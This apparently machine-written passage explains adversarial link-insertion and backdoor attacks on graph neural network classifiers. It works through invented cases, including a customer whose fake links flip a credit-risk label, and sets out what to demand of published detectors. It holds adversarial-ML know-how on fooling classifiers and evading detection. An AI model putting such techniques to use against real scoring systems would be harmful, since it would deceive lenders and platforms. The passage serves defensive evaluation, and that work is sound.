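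The table gives the share of nodes whose most probable class changes when they gain links to the other class. It also gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier with and without the links.

| K | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy with links | 1 link added | 2 added | 4 added | As many as the node has, plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
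| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* counts an attack as successful only if the classifier was right before the attack and the attack changed its prediction without changing the node's most probable class. A classifier that keeps its old prediction after the most probable class has changed is "over-robust". For a GCN with K = 0.5, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness when the attacker could add as many links as the node already had.

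The accuracy columns also show how far to trust a features-only check. With K = 1, the two best classifiers must disagree on at least 23% of clean nodes, so a disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. With K = 3, they disagree on 5% to 10% of clean nodes, so a disagreement is stronger evidence.

The calculation is hard to apply to a real attack mainly because it treats every link as genuine. If a paper cites six theory papers, that is evidence that it is about theory, but citations that someone inserted into the database are not evidence, because inserting them doesn't change the paper's content.

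Whether the links are genuine is therefore a separate question from whether the new label is correct, and the alarm and the new label can both be right. If an attacker takes over an honest user's account and uses it for spam, the account's new links reflect its current use. "Spammer" is then the correct label, and a classifier that still labels the account "honest" is wrong.

### Three alarms and their verdicts

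The three cases below are invented. One is a paper about using genetic algorithms to design neural networks, labelled "neural networks". Another is a new account that joined a payment network a week ago. The third is a customer in a credit-scoring graph whom the GNN now predicts to be low risk, but whom an older copy of the graph lists as high risk.

| Check | Interdisciplinary paper | New account | Customer |
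|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in own class | 2 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| Matched honest nodes with agreement as low | 4.3% | 30% | 4.3% |
| Age of the links that disagree | All six date from publication | Both are less than a week old | All six appeared in one week, after three years without a new link |
| Label without those links | Changes back to neural networks | Honest, but uncertain | Changes back to high risk |
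| Features-only prediction | Neural networks 52%, genetic algorithms 46% | Honest, 70% | High risk, 97% |
| Same pattern elsewhere | None | None | Nine other high-risk customers gained links to the same six people |
| Origin of the links | All six are in the printed reference list | Two ordinary payments, with no further records | The six people say they don't know the customer |

**The paper's alarm reflects ordinary structure.** The paper's agreement score is as low as the customer's, and removing the six links changes both labels back, so neither result separates the two cases. The reference list does, because it shows that the citations are real. The features-only prediction also explains why the GNN is unsure about the topic. "Genetic algorithms" is a reasonable label for this paper, and someone who disagrees should correct the label without treating the alarm as a security incident.

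**It remains unclear whether the new account is honest.** Nearly a third of honest accounts of the same age and size have agreement as low, so the alarm is weak evidence of an attack. Removing both links leaves only the features, which weakly suggest that the account is honest. This evidence doesn't justify blocking the account, or recording it as clean and adding it to the calibration set.

The sensible course is to limit what the account can do and score it again later. Suppose an honest account's later links agree with it 80% of the time and an attacker's 25%. If five of the next six links agree, that is about 90 times as likely for an honest account as for an attacker. An attacker who chooses neighbours carefully could produce the same result, so it justifies lifting the ordinary restrictions but not exempting the account from future checks.

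The customer is attacking the classifier. The link dates and the confident features-only prediction already made this likely. The nine other customers make coincidence unlikely, and the six people's answers confirm that the links are fake. Fake links don't improve the customer's ability to repay a loan, so the new label is wrong. The defender should delete the six links, restore the high-risk label and check the nine other customers.

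### What to demand of a published detector

Results on heterophilous graphs should be among the first things to look for, and they should include the TPR and FPR, because a defence can get perfect accuracy by deleting every edge, as GNNGuard did on Chameleon. RIGBD's tests on heterophilous graphs are a better model, since they report what share of the backdoored nodes it found and what share of its flags were correct. On Texas, it found 80% of the 20 backdoored nodes, and 70% of its flags were correct, so it flagged about 16 backdoored nodes and seven clean ones. This is clearly worse than on Cora, where it found every target of the same attack without a false flag.

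A detector also needs a test on an unattacked graph. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be high merely because the test contains many attacked nodes. On OGB-arxiv, RIGBD found 95.6% of UGBA's 565 targets with a precision of 96.3%, which implies about 21 clean nodes among its flags. With only 56 targets, the same detection rate and the same number of false flags, precision would fall to about 72%. On clean graphs, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the results for that test don't include how many nodes it flagged. A buyer should ask for that number, broken down by class and by number of neighbours.

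The choice of targets can distort results just as much. Ngo and colleagues found that most studies copy Nettack's selection, which takes the ten correctly classified nodes with the largest margin between the true class and the next, the ten with the smallest margin, and 20 at random. This selection ignores how many neighbours a node has and may under-represent well-connected nodes. On three homophilous graphs, attacks made undefended models misclassify the best-connected targets only 5% to 28% of the time.

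If too few of the targets are well connected, the results probably overstate how well a detector works, because a single bad link changes the agreement score much more in a small neighbourhood than in a large one.

Ngo and colleagues use 50 targets: ten each with the most neighbours, the fewest neighbours, the largest margin and the smallest margin, and ten chosen at random. They repeat the selection over five splits of the data, with three runs each. The repetition matters because finding eight of ten targets in a single run is compatible with an underlying true positive rate (TPR) from about 44% to 97%. Evaluations of a detector should report the TPR for each group and should also test triggers with several edges, triggers hidden in features, and adaptive attacks.
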